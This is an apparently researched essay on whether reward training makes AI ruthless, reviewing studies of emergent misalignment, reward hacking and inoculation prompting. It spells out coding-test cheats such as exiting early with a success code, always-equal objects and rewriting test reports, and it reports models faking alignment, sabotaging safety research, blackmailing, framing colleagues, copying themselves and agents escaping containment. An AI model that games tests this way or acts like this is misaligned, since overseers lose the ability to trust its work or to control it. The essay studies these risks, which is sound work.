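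One is consequentialism, which for Byrnes means that the AI has desires about how the future turns out and searches for actions that fulfil them. RL and planning algorithms do this by whatever means are available, so Byrnes expects them to be ruthless unless somebody works out how to prevent it. For example, an algorithm that scores points when a person is happy may forcibly drug that person, and one that loses points for lying learns not to get caught.

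The other explanation is imitation. The AI predicts what a skilled person would do and then does it, and most skilled people aren't ruthless. *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), an earlier essay by Byrnes, explains why a model that copies people's skill also copies their restraint. If you see Ahmed queueing for ice cream, you learn that queueing leads to ice cream, but this doesn't make you want to queue unless you already like ice cream. In pretraining, by contrast, a model learns to produce what it sees. If the letter "a" follows a certain passage in the training text, the model becomes more likely to write "a" there itself, so it picks up polite behaviour without needing a reason to be polite.

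Byrnes concludes from this that one of two things will happen. Language models may keep getting their abilities mainly from imitation, in which case they will never get far beyond human knowledge, and superintelligence will come from another kind of AI that relies on consequentialism. Alternatively, somebody may find a way to take language models far beyond human knowledge, which can only work by giving them the full power of consequentialism. Byrnes expects the first outcome, but argues that both lead to ruthless AI by default.

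People are an awkward case for this argument because, on Byrnes's own account, human brains also run on RL and planning. Byrnes answers that evolution gave people social instincts, and that nobody yet knows how to write the equivalent for a machine. "By default" therefore means "until someone solves this problem". In a forum comment, Byrnes calls the argument from training very strong but not airtight, and says it doesn't fully apply to today's language models.

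Several commenters on the 2026 essay doubt that the two explanations are the only ones. One points out that people learn a great deal from random observations that surprise them, which is neither imitation nor a search for the best route to a goal. Another suggests that reward training on top of imitation might produce a consequentialist with human-like goals, like a good scientist who pursues a result for years without sabotaging anyone. Whether that is realistic depends on how much reward training changes what the model learned from imitation.

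### Counting the bits

Byrnes estimates that 99% of current models' competent behaviour comes from imitation. To support this, *Foom & Doom 2* gives a "somewhat-made-up" example of asking a model for a difficult mathematical proof. Each stage of training raises the probability of a correct answer, and its contribution in bits is the number of times it doubles that probability.

| After this stage | Probability of a correct proof | Bits added |
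|---|---|---|
| Random starting parameters | $10^{-50}$ | – |
| Pretraining | 0.1% | 156 |
| RL from human feedback | 1% | 3.3 |
| RL on checkable tasks | 30% | 4.9 |

Pretraining supplies 95% of the total rather than 99%, but the point is the same. Byrnes concludes that post-training mostly selects among the behaviour patterns that pretraining produced, and seldom builds new ones.

The percentage depends heavily on the starting figure, though. A random network that picks each token from a vocabulary of 100,000 would write a particular 1,000-token proof with probability $10^{-5000}$. Pretraining would then supply about 16,600 bits, and its share would rise to 99.95% even though the reward training is unchanged. The share mostly measures how unlikely random typing is to produce a given long text.

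Bits are an even worse guide to a model's aims. In the failing-test example, a random network has practically no chance of writing either a proper fix or a hardcoded answer, and pretraining supplies an enormous number of bits towards both. Those bits cancel when the model chooses between the two, so the choice depends only on the ratio of their probabilities. Imitating programmers leaves proper fixes 14 times as common as hardcoding, a preference of 3.8 bits. RL with a weak penalty for drifting from the starting model ($\beta = 0.1$) leaves the model's knowledge of programming intact but makes hardcoding about four times as common as fixing, a shift of 5.8 bits.

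Byrnes doesn't deny this, and the same essay describes how it might happen. After pretraining, some of a model's behaviour is nice and stays nice, a smaller part is nice only until there is an opportunity for betrayal, and the rest is incoherent or grumpy. RL from human feedback removes most of the incoherent and grumpy behaviour. It rewards both kinds of niceness equally, so their ratio stays the same. RL on checkable tasks then selects for success by any means, and Byrnes expects this to favour the treacherous part.

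Suppose that genuine niceness starts out 99 times as common as the treacherous kind. Making them equally common would take 6.6 bits, fewer than the 8.2 that the two kinds of reward training supply in the proof example. This would take far more training if treachery only occasionally helped to pass a test, and would never happen if treachery didn't help at all. We therefore need to estimate how much better treachery scores on the tasks developers actually use, and the total amount of ability that came from text doesn't help with that.

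Byrnes also argues that reward training changes the model's parameters much less than pretraining does, because most of the computation in RL on checkable tasks goes into generating attempts. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025), Mukherjee and colleagues found that RL changed only 5% to 30% of the parameters in the models they examined. But a small change to the parameters can change behavior a lot, for example if those parameters affect whether the model fixes a problem or hardcodes the answer. Byrnes warns in *Foom & Doom 2* that his generalization may fail if developers scale RL up far enough, and that we should then worry more about scheming. Some developers, such as Cursor with Composer 1.5, are already moving toward larger-scale RL.

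### Drawing out ability or creating it

In a footnote to the 2026 essay, Byrnes cites papers that play down what RL adds. The best known is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025) by Yue, Chen and colleagues. They gave base models and their RL-trained versions the same problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, and counted a problem as solved if any of $k$ attempts was right. For a problem that a model solves with probability $p$ on each attempt, that happens with probability

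$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

The RL-trained models did better than the base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

An example with two problems shows how this can happen. Suppose the base model solves an easy problem 40% of the time and a hard one 2% of the time, and RL raises the easy one to 95% but lowers the hard one to 0%. On single attempts, the RL-trained model averages 47.5% and the base model 21%. Given 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the RL-trained model solves only the easy one. Yue and colleagues conclude that the RL methods they tested made models better at finding answers the base model could already find, but somewhat narrowed the range of problems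 they could solve. Distillation from a stronger model did expand that range.

In Byrnes's imaginary example, the pretrained model produces a proof in 0.1% of attempts, so it needs about 1,000 attempts on average. After RL, the success rate is 30% and the model needs three or four. RL greatly reduces the number of attempts, but the pretrained model could already produce the proof.

Two other papers that Byrnes cites try to get the benefit of RL without doing any. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) leave a base model's parameters alone and change only how they sample answers, raising the probability of each whole answer to a power and rescaling. This makes likely answers even more likely, and it nearly matched RL or beat it on several benchmarks. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), Venhoff and colleagues steer a base model's internal activity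 at selected moments towards kinds of reasoning they found in a reasoning model. They closed up to 91% of the performance gap between the two models by steering only 12% of the tokens.

These results are good evidence about mathematical ability, but not about aims. Raising each probability in the programmers' 70/25/5 split to the fourth power gives a sharper version of the same imitator, which writes a proper fix 98.4% of the time and hardcodes about once in 39,000 attempts. A perfect maximizer of passed tests would hardcode every time. Sharpening and reward maximization look alike in mathematics because the most likely answer is often correct, but they change a model's behavior in opposite directions when the common human response differs from the best-scoring one.

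Tests of ability that count any correct answer as a success give credit for luck. Answers in the AIME, a popular maths competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random has a 64% chance of finding the correct one within 1,024 attempts. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore had another model check the reasoning as well as the answer. By this measure, the RL-trained model stayed ahead of the base model on AIME problems however many attempts both had.

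In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argued that earlier training runs had been too short to show what reward training can add. They used it to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mixture of tasks, including logic puzzles. The trained model solved some kinds of problem that the starting model failed on every attempt, and it improved most where the starting model had been weakest. But the starting model had been distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a reward-trained model, so the experiment doesn't show how much reward training changes a model that has only imitated people.

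The clearest evidence that reward training can teach new skills comes from *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) by Yuan, Chen and colleagues. They invented functions that transform strings of letters, gave them meaningless names so that no model could have seen them before, and taught a model each one separately. They then rewarded the model for correctly applying one function to the output of another. It learned to do this with pairs it had not practised and with longer chains than any it had seen in training. Imitation training on correct solutions to the same problems didn't have this effect.

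This helps to reconcile the two camps. RL can't reinforce an attempt that the model never makes, but each round of training changes which attempts it makes next. A model that gets each step of a ten-step problem right 10% of the time would solve the whole problem once in ten billion attempts, so training on that problem directly is hopeless. But it would solve two-step problems once in a hundred attempts, which is often enough to learn from. If practice on those raises its accuracy to 90% per step, it will solve the ten-step problem 35% of the time. In one sense the base model could already do every step, but no realistic amount of sampling from it would have produced the complete solution.

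### When the rules change

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compares how models trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) perform when a task changes after training. One task was a card game in which the player uses arithmetic to combine the values of four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but the test instructions changed their values to 11, 12 and 13. The other task was finding a route through city streets, using compass directions in training and left and right in the test.

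| Accuracy under the new rules | Before further training | After supervised fine-tuning | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Navigation | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

The fine-tuned model had learned to produce the kind of answer that fit the old rules, and kept doing so after the rules changed. The RL-trained model had learned something closer to reading the rules and applying them. But both versions started from a model with some supervised fine-tuning. Without that step, RL failed because the model's answers were too disorganized for the program to score.

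Later work attributes much of the contrast to the fine-tuning examples. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that a model fine-tuned on a fixed set of instructions learns to ignore them because they never vary. When the demonstrations included varied instructions and worked reasoning, ordinary fine-tuning matched or beat RL on the card game and on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

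Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Compatibility-Aware Dynamic Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, look instead at which demonstrations suit the model. They build on the version of fine-tuning by Wu and colleagues that cancels the extra weight on unlikely tokens. For each demonstration, they measure how improbable the model finds it compared with the rest of the batch, in standard deviations $\hat{c}$, and multiply its influence by

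$$w = \exp(-\max(0, \hat{c}))$$

Zhou and colleagues give harder demonstrations less weight in fine-tuning. A demonstration of average difficulty or easier counts in full, one that is a standard deviation harder counts 37%, and one that is two standard deviations harder counts 14%. Late in training, they replace a small number of persistently difficult demonstrations with the model's own answers. Without using any reward, they report better results than ordinary fine-tuning across mathematical benchmarks, with the biggest gains on the hardest benchmarks. They still describe the gap between supervised fine-tuning and RL as a central challenge.

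Better generalization can make a model more useful, but also more capable of pursuing the wrong aim. A model that applies the new value of a king has understood the task, and one hopes that it would understand other instructions equally well. But RL rewarded it for making 24, and a model that has learned to get a result under changing rules is also better at getting the wrong result under them. The CoinRun agents, for example, still jumped well while pursuing the wrong goal. An imitator that falls to 1.3% when the street directions change is useless, but it also won't pursue any goal competently in a city it doesn't know.

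### Why practice on its own answers keeps a model close to its start

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, asked why RL does less damage than fine-tuning to abilities unrelated to the new task. They trained language models with each method on mathematics, science questions and software tool use until the two methods performed equally well, then tested the models on unrelated benchmarks. The RL-trained models had forgotten less. How much a model forgot depended mostly on how far its answers on the new task had diverged from the starting model's, measured by KL divergence.

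One study used a toy problem to investigate why RL causes less forgetting than fine-tuning. A small network sees a handwritten digit and must name any even digit if it is even, or any odd digit if it is odd. For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. Many different policies are therefore perfect, some close to what the network already does and some far away. Fine-tuning moves the network to whichever policy the labels follow. RL samples the network's own answers and strengthens the correct ones, so it tends to reach a perfect policy nearby. KL divergence, which measures how far the trained policy is from the original, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the toy problem and about 71% in the language models.

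The same thing would happen with the programmers if every attempt that changes the code passed, whether by a fix or by hardcoding. An imitator that starts with 70% fixes, 25% requests for help and 5% hardcoding, and then only stops asking for help, ends with 93% fixes and 7% hardcoding, a divergence of 0.29 from its start. Training it on demonstrations of only hardcoding would earn the same reward but move it ten times as far, to a divergence of 3.0. Because that larger change earns no extra reward, on-policy training doesn't push the model toward it.

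Reward training favors hardcoding once hardcoding passes more often than fixing, as it does in the original example. It keeps a model close to where it started only when choosing among solutions that score about equally well, and the worry about ruthlessness concerns cases where the ruthless solution scores better. Shenfeld and colleagues also measured forgetting mainly on tests of knowledge and skill. A model could keep all its general knowledge and still lose some of its reluctance to deceive people.

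The protection against forgetting doesn't come from the reward, either. When the researchers found the correct labels closest to the network's existing behaviour in the toy problem and fine-tuned on those, the network forgot even less than with RL. In 2026 Shenfeld and other colleagues turned this into a practical method in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. The model acts as its own teacher when it is given a demonstration. It then makes its own attempts without the demonstration and learns from them to answer as the teacher would. An imitator trained this way gets the protection of on-policy training without having its results scored.

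### A comparison on instrumental goals

If reward training produces consequentialists, they should tend to pursue things that help with almost any goal, such as staying switched on, gathering resources and copying themselves. He, Li and colleagues tested for this in *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), named after a thought experiment about an AI that is told to make paperclips and turns the world into them. Their set of scenarios, InstrumentalEval, gives a model a task and an opportunity to pursue these instrumental goals. They compared models optimized directly with RL, such as OpenAI's o1, with models whose reward training came mainly from human feedback. In one case, a model told to make money began trying to copy itself.

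He and colleagues expected the more heavily reward-trained models to do this more often, and the results tended in that direction. But the study can't show whether RL was the cause, because the models differ in other ways. A reasoning model such as o1 writes out long deliberations before it answers, is generally more capable than an ordinary chatbot, and has had different safety training. Ordinary chatbots are also reward-trained, through human feedback, so neither group consists of pure imitators.

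Ability alone could produce a large difference in how often models seek power. Suppose two models are equally willing to copy themselves, and each does so in 30% of the scenarios where it identifies copying as an option. If the weaker model identifies the option in 40% of scenarios and the stronger one in 90%, the weaker model copies itself in 12% of all scenarios and the stronger one in 27%. Judged by these totals alone, the stronger model would seem more than twice as inclined to seek power.

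The scenarios also exist only as text, and those about an AI with an all-important objective resemble a lot of science fiction. A base model would probably continue some of them by having the AI try to break free, because that is how such stories go. Comparing saved versions of one model from successive points in its RL removes most of these problems, so the experiments on o3 and its graders are more informative about what reward training does. They found a growing tendency to side with the grader, but they didn't measure the tendency to seek resources or survival that InstrumentalEval was designed to test.

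### The 2026 proofs as a test

Byrnes's either-or implies that models that draw mainly on imitation will never make discoveries far outside what people have written. Events could prove this prediction wrong. In 2026, language models began to solve problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that a member of staff had asked an unreleased research version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where the zeta function takes the value zero. Claude didn't prove it, but did improve a longstanding lower bound on the fraction of zeros that lie where the hypothesis predicts. Two of the company's mathematicians examined the argument, and Claude and another employee produced a version that a computer could check. In November, the hypothesis itself was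 proved using AI.

Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, resolved or made substantial progress on decades-old problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The problems range from high-dimensional geometry and group theory to quantum complexity, the study of what quantum computers can do efficiently.

The answers weren't in the training data, so the models can't have been repeating them, but it is harder to judge how far the models went beyond what people knew. Anthropic presents the August result as an extension of mathematicians' ideas in a surprising direction. A dispute over another famous problem shows how human work could contribute unnoticed. The forum user anaguma reports in *anaguma's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI researchers told the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster that an internal model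 had proved a result on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The proof shows that a solution can break down in finite time even when the force on the fluid is smooth. Buckmaster and a collaborator had spent a year on the problem with AI tools, including OpenAI's Codex, and Buckmaster worried that OpenAI had trained on the drafts they had put into it. If it had, the two of them would have done some of the work behind the model's proof.

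Astra, like OpenAI's other reasoning models, has had reward training as well as imitation training, so its results can't show what a pure imitator could do. A fairer test of Byrnes's claim would give Astra's base model the same problems, a proof checker and a very large number of attempts. If the base model found some of the proofs, imitation training would have made it much more capable than Byrnes thinks possible. Otherwise, Astra's success would be due to its reward training.

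Byrnes's standard is higher than a single proof, however. In the discussion under the 2026 essay, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world to explore, and opening it after the equivalent of thousands of years. People in such a position invented writing, science and industry with no outside help. Byrnes thinks that today's language models couldn't do anything similar, because each new field builds on the one before, and a model can't work fluently with a large body of new concepts unless they are in its parameters, not just its input.

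Byrnes gives the example of a long succession of clever people who have never heard of matrices and try to invent linear algebra, each working for one hour and leaving notes for the next. However good the notes are, an hour isn't enough to absorb their predecessors' concepts, so progress stops. Byrnes also says a model can learn category theory, along with beginners' misconceptions about it, from the diaries of a thousand students without learning how to make sense of a field that doesn't exist yet. Laskin and colleagues trained a transformer to imitate learners, and it learned to improve at new tasks. This is some evidence against Byrnes's view, though the tasks were tiny and closely related.

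Proving a theorem that mathematicians have been discussing since 1859 doesn't meet this standard, because they had already supplied the question and most of the concepts. The 2026 results are strong evidence against the simpler reading, that language models will stay close to what people have already worked out. On 4 December 2026, when most of these results were already public, Byrnes (2026) again described the brain's learning algorithm in *My AGI safety research* as "different from and more powerful than LLMs". Byrnes copied the passage from the previous year's review with minor updates, so it shows an unchanged position but doesn't explain how the proofs fit with it.

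The results favour the second half of the either-or, which Byrnes thought less likely, in which somebody takes language models themselves far beyond human knowledge. One would also expect this from the recent history of training, since mathematics is unusually well suited to RL on checkable tasks. In the sealed-box discussion, Byrnes argues that models that learn from their own ideas need some ground truth for deciding which ideas to keep, or their errors will pile up. A proof checker provides that ground truth with almost no effort, but nobody has a comparable checker for a business plan or a theory of history.

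### Whether the ruthlessness has appeared

The second half also includes the prediction that such models will be ruthless by default. This hardly matters if the models only do mathematics. Byrnes is content for ruthless programs to play chess and design chips, and the most ruthless way to get a proof past a checker is to find a valid proof or a bug in the checker. The prediction becomes interesting when the same models work as agents with people and on other people's computers.

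Some of what AI agents did in 2026 looks like the beginning of what Byrnes describes. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts that agents broke loose within OpenAI in May, soon reached the internet, and by July were hacking other companies. It also reports a similar incident at Anthropic in which agents manipulated people, and says that groups of agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien campaign against building superintelligence, and their account summarizes the year's most alarming events, so it doesn't show how often agents behaved well. Still, breaking into a company to finish a task is a clear example of pursuing a result by any means available.

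By Byrnes's definition, a ruthless AI lies, cheats and steals whenever that is selfishly beneficial, and doesn't care whether anyone lives or dies. The incidents are much better evidence that models cheat on tasks than that they are indifferent to human life. Yudkowsky and colleagues also report that the agents debated with one another, chose leaders and took self-sacrificial action, which is odd conduct for a selfish schemer. It would make equal sense for agents that put a shared objective above their own survival and for models continuing the kind of story in which rebels sacrifice themselves for the group.

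Continued good behaviour would not refute Byrnes either, because his prediction is about superintelligence. The disagreement is over what happens as models do more of their learning after pretraining. Byrnes expects this later learning to dilute the effect of imitation. If every later round of learning used as much material as pretraining did, the original human text would make up half of the total after one round and 1% after 99, and the objective that selects the new material would determine nearly everything.

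One commenter accepts the arithmetic but not the conclusion, because developers could add training in good character to every round. If it made up a tenth of each round, its share would stay at a tenth however long the process continued. The commenter thinks this has a more than 50% chance of keeping such AIs nice, but is less confident about superintelligence. Whether a tenth is enough depends on how much the rest of the training rewards bad character, which the count of bits doesn't measure. Byrnes asks in reply where the training data for all those later rounds will come from, and what will determine which data is good.

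## What a model learns when it is shown cheating and when it is rewarded for it

Researchers can partly measure how much bad character a model picks up when it is rewarded for cheating. They teach a model one narrow kind of misconduct, either by fine-tuning it on examples or by rewarding it for cheating, and then test it in situations where there is nothing to cheat at. Most of the cheating in these experiments is specification gaming, though the papers usually call it reward hacking.

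### Showing a model bad code

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on conversations in which a user asks for Python code and the assistant supplies code with security holes. The user never asks for the holes and the assistant never mentions them. Afterwards the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, because training on one narrow kind of misconduct had led to many other kinds. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 20% of the model's answers to a set of open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, were misaligned (harmful, deceptive or hostile to people). The figure was 65% when the questions were worded like a coding task.

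They also trained two control models. One learned from secure answers to the same requests. The other learned from the same insecure code, but the users in its examples asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class. Neither became broadly misaligned on the standard questions, so insecure code alone can't cause the effect. Dubiński and colleagues later found that GPT-4.1, trained on the requested insecure code, does give misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the questions include similar classroom wording.

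*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025) is closer to cheating on a test than writing insecure code is. It is a set of toy conversations in which the assistant games whatever measure is used to score it. Yudelson and Ivanov note in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* that many of these tasks have nothing to do with computers. Models fine-tuned on the conversations went on to cheat on new kinds of task, sometimes more seriously than in the examples, and some but not all of them also became misaligned in other ways. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) reproduced the result with GPT-4.1 in *Inoculation Prompting*. A control model fine-tuned on very similar conversations without the cheating did not become misaligned.

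In imitation training, the form of the examples matters as well as their content. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* that fine-tuning on human-written documents did not reliably produce emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning did produce it when they turned the content of those documents into pairs of instructions and responses, which, unlike the documents, show an assistant behaving badly.

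### Rewarding a model for cheating

In November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar spread from reward training. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, describe the procedure, which they repeated at the UK AI Security Institute:

1. Start with a pretrained model and tell it about some ways to cheat on coding tests. One version of the experiment puts the descriptions in the prompt. The other trains the model on invented documents, such as blog posts and research papers, that mention the cheats.
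2. Apply RL on coding tasks where the cheats work. One cheat ends the program with a success code before any test has run. Another creates an object that counts as equal to anything, so that every comparison succeeds. A third changes the test report to say "passed".
3. Once the model cheats regularly, test it on unrelated matters.

In an Anthropic experiment that used coding tasks from its real training of Claude, the models that learned to cheat also pretended to share their developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety research. After RL from human feedback on ordinary conversations, the models no longer showed misalignment in tests that resembled conversations, but Dubiński and colleagues note that up to 70% of the misalignment remained when the models worked as agents.

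Outsiders can't repeat the experiment exactly because they have neither Claude's parameters nor Anthropic's tasks. Three teams have tried something close to it with open models: Golechha and colleagues, Yudelson and Ivanov, and Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*. Their results vary a great deal.

| Study | Models | How the model learned of the cheats | Misalignment after it learned to cheat |
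|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Anthropic's own | Prompt or invented documents | Strong on all their tests |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3 70B | Prompt | Combined score of 0.25 to 0.36, clearly above models that never cheated |
| Golechha and colleagues | Four models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families | Prompt or invented documents | Average rate of 4% to 9% in the worst prompted runs, and 6% to 13% with documents |
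| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b | By trial and error | Around 1% or less, with no clear change from before training |

Jose and Stastny's experiment has the clearest controls. They used 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so that an honest solution always failed, and did five training runs in each condition. Their misalignment score averages ten measures, eight from conversations in which another model probes for bad behaviour and two from scenarios in which the model can blackmail someone or frame a colleague. Misalignment rose when cheating increased sharply during training. It didn't rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat, and models trained on a version of the tasks with the loopholes closed also scored lower than those that cheated. This is good evidence that learning to cheat caused the change, at least in this model.

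In the study by Golechha and colleagues, most of the increase came from the scenario about framing a colleague. In it, an AI trading assistant learns that its firm will expand the AI program if one more human manager is found to have broken the rules, and it can invent a violation. One small Olmo model invented one 65% of the time, yet gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of Betley's questions. A model's average over such tests is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave on any one of them.

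Yudelson and Ivanov's models learned to cheat. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and on tasks where the researchers had tried to rule out any universal trick, it replaced the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reports success. Both models also cheated more on tasks they had never practised. But they showed no sign of malice, and they weren't very determined cheats. In a maze task, the model usually didn't search the files for the program that calculated its reward, though it exploited that program on the few occasions when it did.

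Published results may exaggerate how easily rewarding a model for cheating leads to other misbehavior. A commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post says several groups tried to produce emergent misalignment this way, failed, and never published.

### The same misconduct by both routes

Yudelson and Ivanov also fine-tuned the same two models on insecure code, and both became broadly misaligned. This does not by itself establish that showing a model misconduct is more dangerous than rewarding it, because the two misdeeds are different. Somebody who hides security holes in a stranger's program betrays that person, whereas somebody who games a badly written test may just want to be finished with it.

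Reward training can also produce a broadly misaligned model when the rewarded behavior is worse. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes versions of OpenAI's o3-mini that were rewarded for writing insecure code or giving wrong advice. The original model's written reasoning often referred to its role as ChatGPT. After the RL, it sometimes referred instead to a "bad boy" persona or to other characters known from attempts to get around ChatGPT's rules. Models rewarded for wrong advice mentioned such characters on many more prompts than models rewarded for correct advice. So what a model is rewarded for probably matters more than whether the training is imitation or RL.

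Golechha and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. In their experiments, neither fine-tuning on insecure code nor rewarding cheating had a large effect on the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model. The fine-tuning raised its average misalignment rate by only about 4 percentage points, and rewarding cheating brought the average to 8.6% in the worst prompted run.

A cleaner comparison would use the same misconduct for both training methods. Researchers could save the transcripts in which Yudelson and Ivanov's GPT-OSS cheats, fine-tune a fresh copy of GPT-OSS on them, and see whether it becomes hostile. If it does, the training method matters. If it stays as harmless as the reward-trained model, the insecure code caused the difference in the earlier comparison.

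### Asking for the cheat

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned a small model on solutions that hardcode the answer to a test. In one version, they added a line to each training prompt asking for code that works on the given test case and fails on everything else, then left the line out when they tested the model. This model hardcoded less and solved more problems correctly than one trained on the same solutions without the added line. With two of their four prompts, it solved more problems than it had before training, although every solution it trained on was a cheat. Unrelated instructions, such as not to write in C#, worked much worse.

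Tan and colleagues, who arrived at the method independently, demonstrated it by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts said "You always speak in Spanish", the finished model answered other questions in English, but often still in capitals. Because the prompt already accounted for the Spanish, the model mainly learned to write in capitals.

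They then fine-tuned the model on insecure code with a prompt that called the model a malicious, evil assistant. The broad misalignment almost disappeared, though the model still wrote insecure code. A prompt that described subtle errors in the code also reduced the misalignment, but a placebo prompt with nearly the same wording and no mention of errors did not.

The method also worked under reward training in two of the three studies that tried it. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that it cut misalignment by 75% to 90%. Jose and Stastny told the model in one prompt that its only goal was to pass the tests and that "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". The model still learned to cheat, but its misalignment score ended up close to that of models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues saw no clear benefit, and on two of their tests the inoculated runs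 were the most misaligned. They ran that comparison with a KL penalty, which they later suspected of reducing misalignment by itself, so there may have been little misalignment left for the method to prevent.

These results suggest that neither the reward alone nor the example alone determines what a model learns. Tan and colleagues trained models to imitate identical answers, and Jose and Stastny gave models the same reward for the same cheats. In both studies, the models behaved differently from one another after training. The formulas for both kinds of training allow for this, because both gradients contain $\log \pi_\theta(a \mid x)$ and an inoculation prompt changes the situation $x$. Neither formula determines how a change made in one situation will carry over to others.

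Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt works by making the behaviour less surprising, so that training has less to change. Suppose that a model hardcodes 5% of the time by default and 90% of the time when the prompt asks for it, and that training brings it to 99%. The change in log-odds is

$$\log\frac{0.99}{0.01} - \log\frac{0.05}{0.95} \approx 7.5 \qquad\text{or}\qquad \log\frac{0.99}{0.01} - \log\frac{0.90}{0.10} \approx 2.4$$

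Inoculation cuts the change by about two-thirds, which leaves less to carry over into other situations. In support of this, Wichers and colleagues found that prompts that made a model misbehave more before training usually protected it better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. The fifth case is harder to explain this way, because none of the prompts made the small base model cheat before training, yet they still protected it. That model hadn't learned to follow instructions at the start, so the prompts may have begun to work only partway through training.

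### What the prompt leaves behind

An inoculated model may still have the trait but show it only in response to certain cues. Dubiński and colleagues gave harmless prompts, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", to GPT-4.1 models that had been trained on insecure code under the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt, and the misalignment came back. The same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

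In another of their experiments, the training data included 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, on subjects like favourite composers. Without inoculation, the trained models gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time. Most models trained with an inoculation prompt about adopting an unexpected character in role play hardly ever gave that name when they had no system prompt. When the researchers restored the training prompt, the rate was nearly 100%. Even the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" triggered the behaviour in some models, presumably because it shared words with the training prompt.

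The effect was weaker when the model had written its own training examples. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on confidently wrong answers to trivia questions, under a prompt that asked for wrong answers. When they gave it that prompt again and asked unrelated questions, 11.6% of its answers were misaligned if it had written the training answers itself, and 21.6% if another model had written them. Both versions were imitation training with no reward. Inoculation may therefore look so effective in RL partly because RL is on-policy, meaning that the model trains on its own outputs. However, the advantage isn't reliable, since on-policy training helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

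### Teaching the excuse in advance

Inoculation prompts help only if the developer controls the prompts during training. Jose and Stastny asked whether they could protect a model beforehand by teaching it the same excuse for cheating. They fine-tuned Llama on about 56,000 invented documents presenting reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses in their tests. The training seemed to instil this view in the model. It described reward hacking favourably when asked directly, continued to do so in debates and under hostile prompts, and rated its own cheating more favourably than the original model did.

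After the same RL, the model given the documents was more misaligned than the model without them. Its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and even the least misaligned of them was more misaligned than any of the five runs without documents. A split that complete would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. The documents alone had already made the model somewhat more willing to use blackmail to stop a monitoring system, but the gap remains when that scenario is left out. Inoculation prompts generally still worked on the model, although one of them became unreliable.

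A second set of documents had the intended effect. About 19,000 of them described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. After RL taught the model to cheat, it cited consequences much more often when explaining its ethical judgements. Neither the documents nor the RL had this effect alone. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can teach a model to associate a new trait with cheating but can't easily remove an association learned in pretraining, which is plausible given that pretraining uses thousands of times more text. They tested only one model and one set of tasks, and a larger or more specific set of documents might work better.

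The training passed every check that developers would normally run, which is worrying for them. A model's stated opinion of cheating was a poor predictor of how cheating would affect it.

### A character or a habit

One explanation for this is that training changes what the model takes the Assistant's character to be. Marks and colleagues treat each training example as evidence about that character. They ask what sort of character would give the example's answer to its request, and predict that training will make the Assistant more like that character.

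Suppose a model assigns a 2% probability to the Assistant being malicious. A malicious assistant inserts security holes half the time, and a decent one does so by mistake 1% of the time. After a single insecure answer, the probability of malice rises to 51%. Now suppose the user had asked for insecure code, which a malicious assistant would provide 95% of the time and a decent one 90% of the time. The probability then stays at about 2%. This calculation matches the results for the control model trained on requested insecure code and for inoculation prompts.

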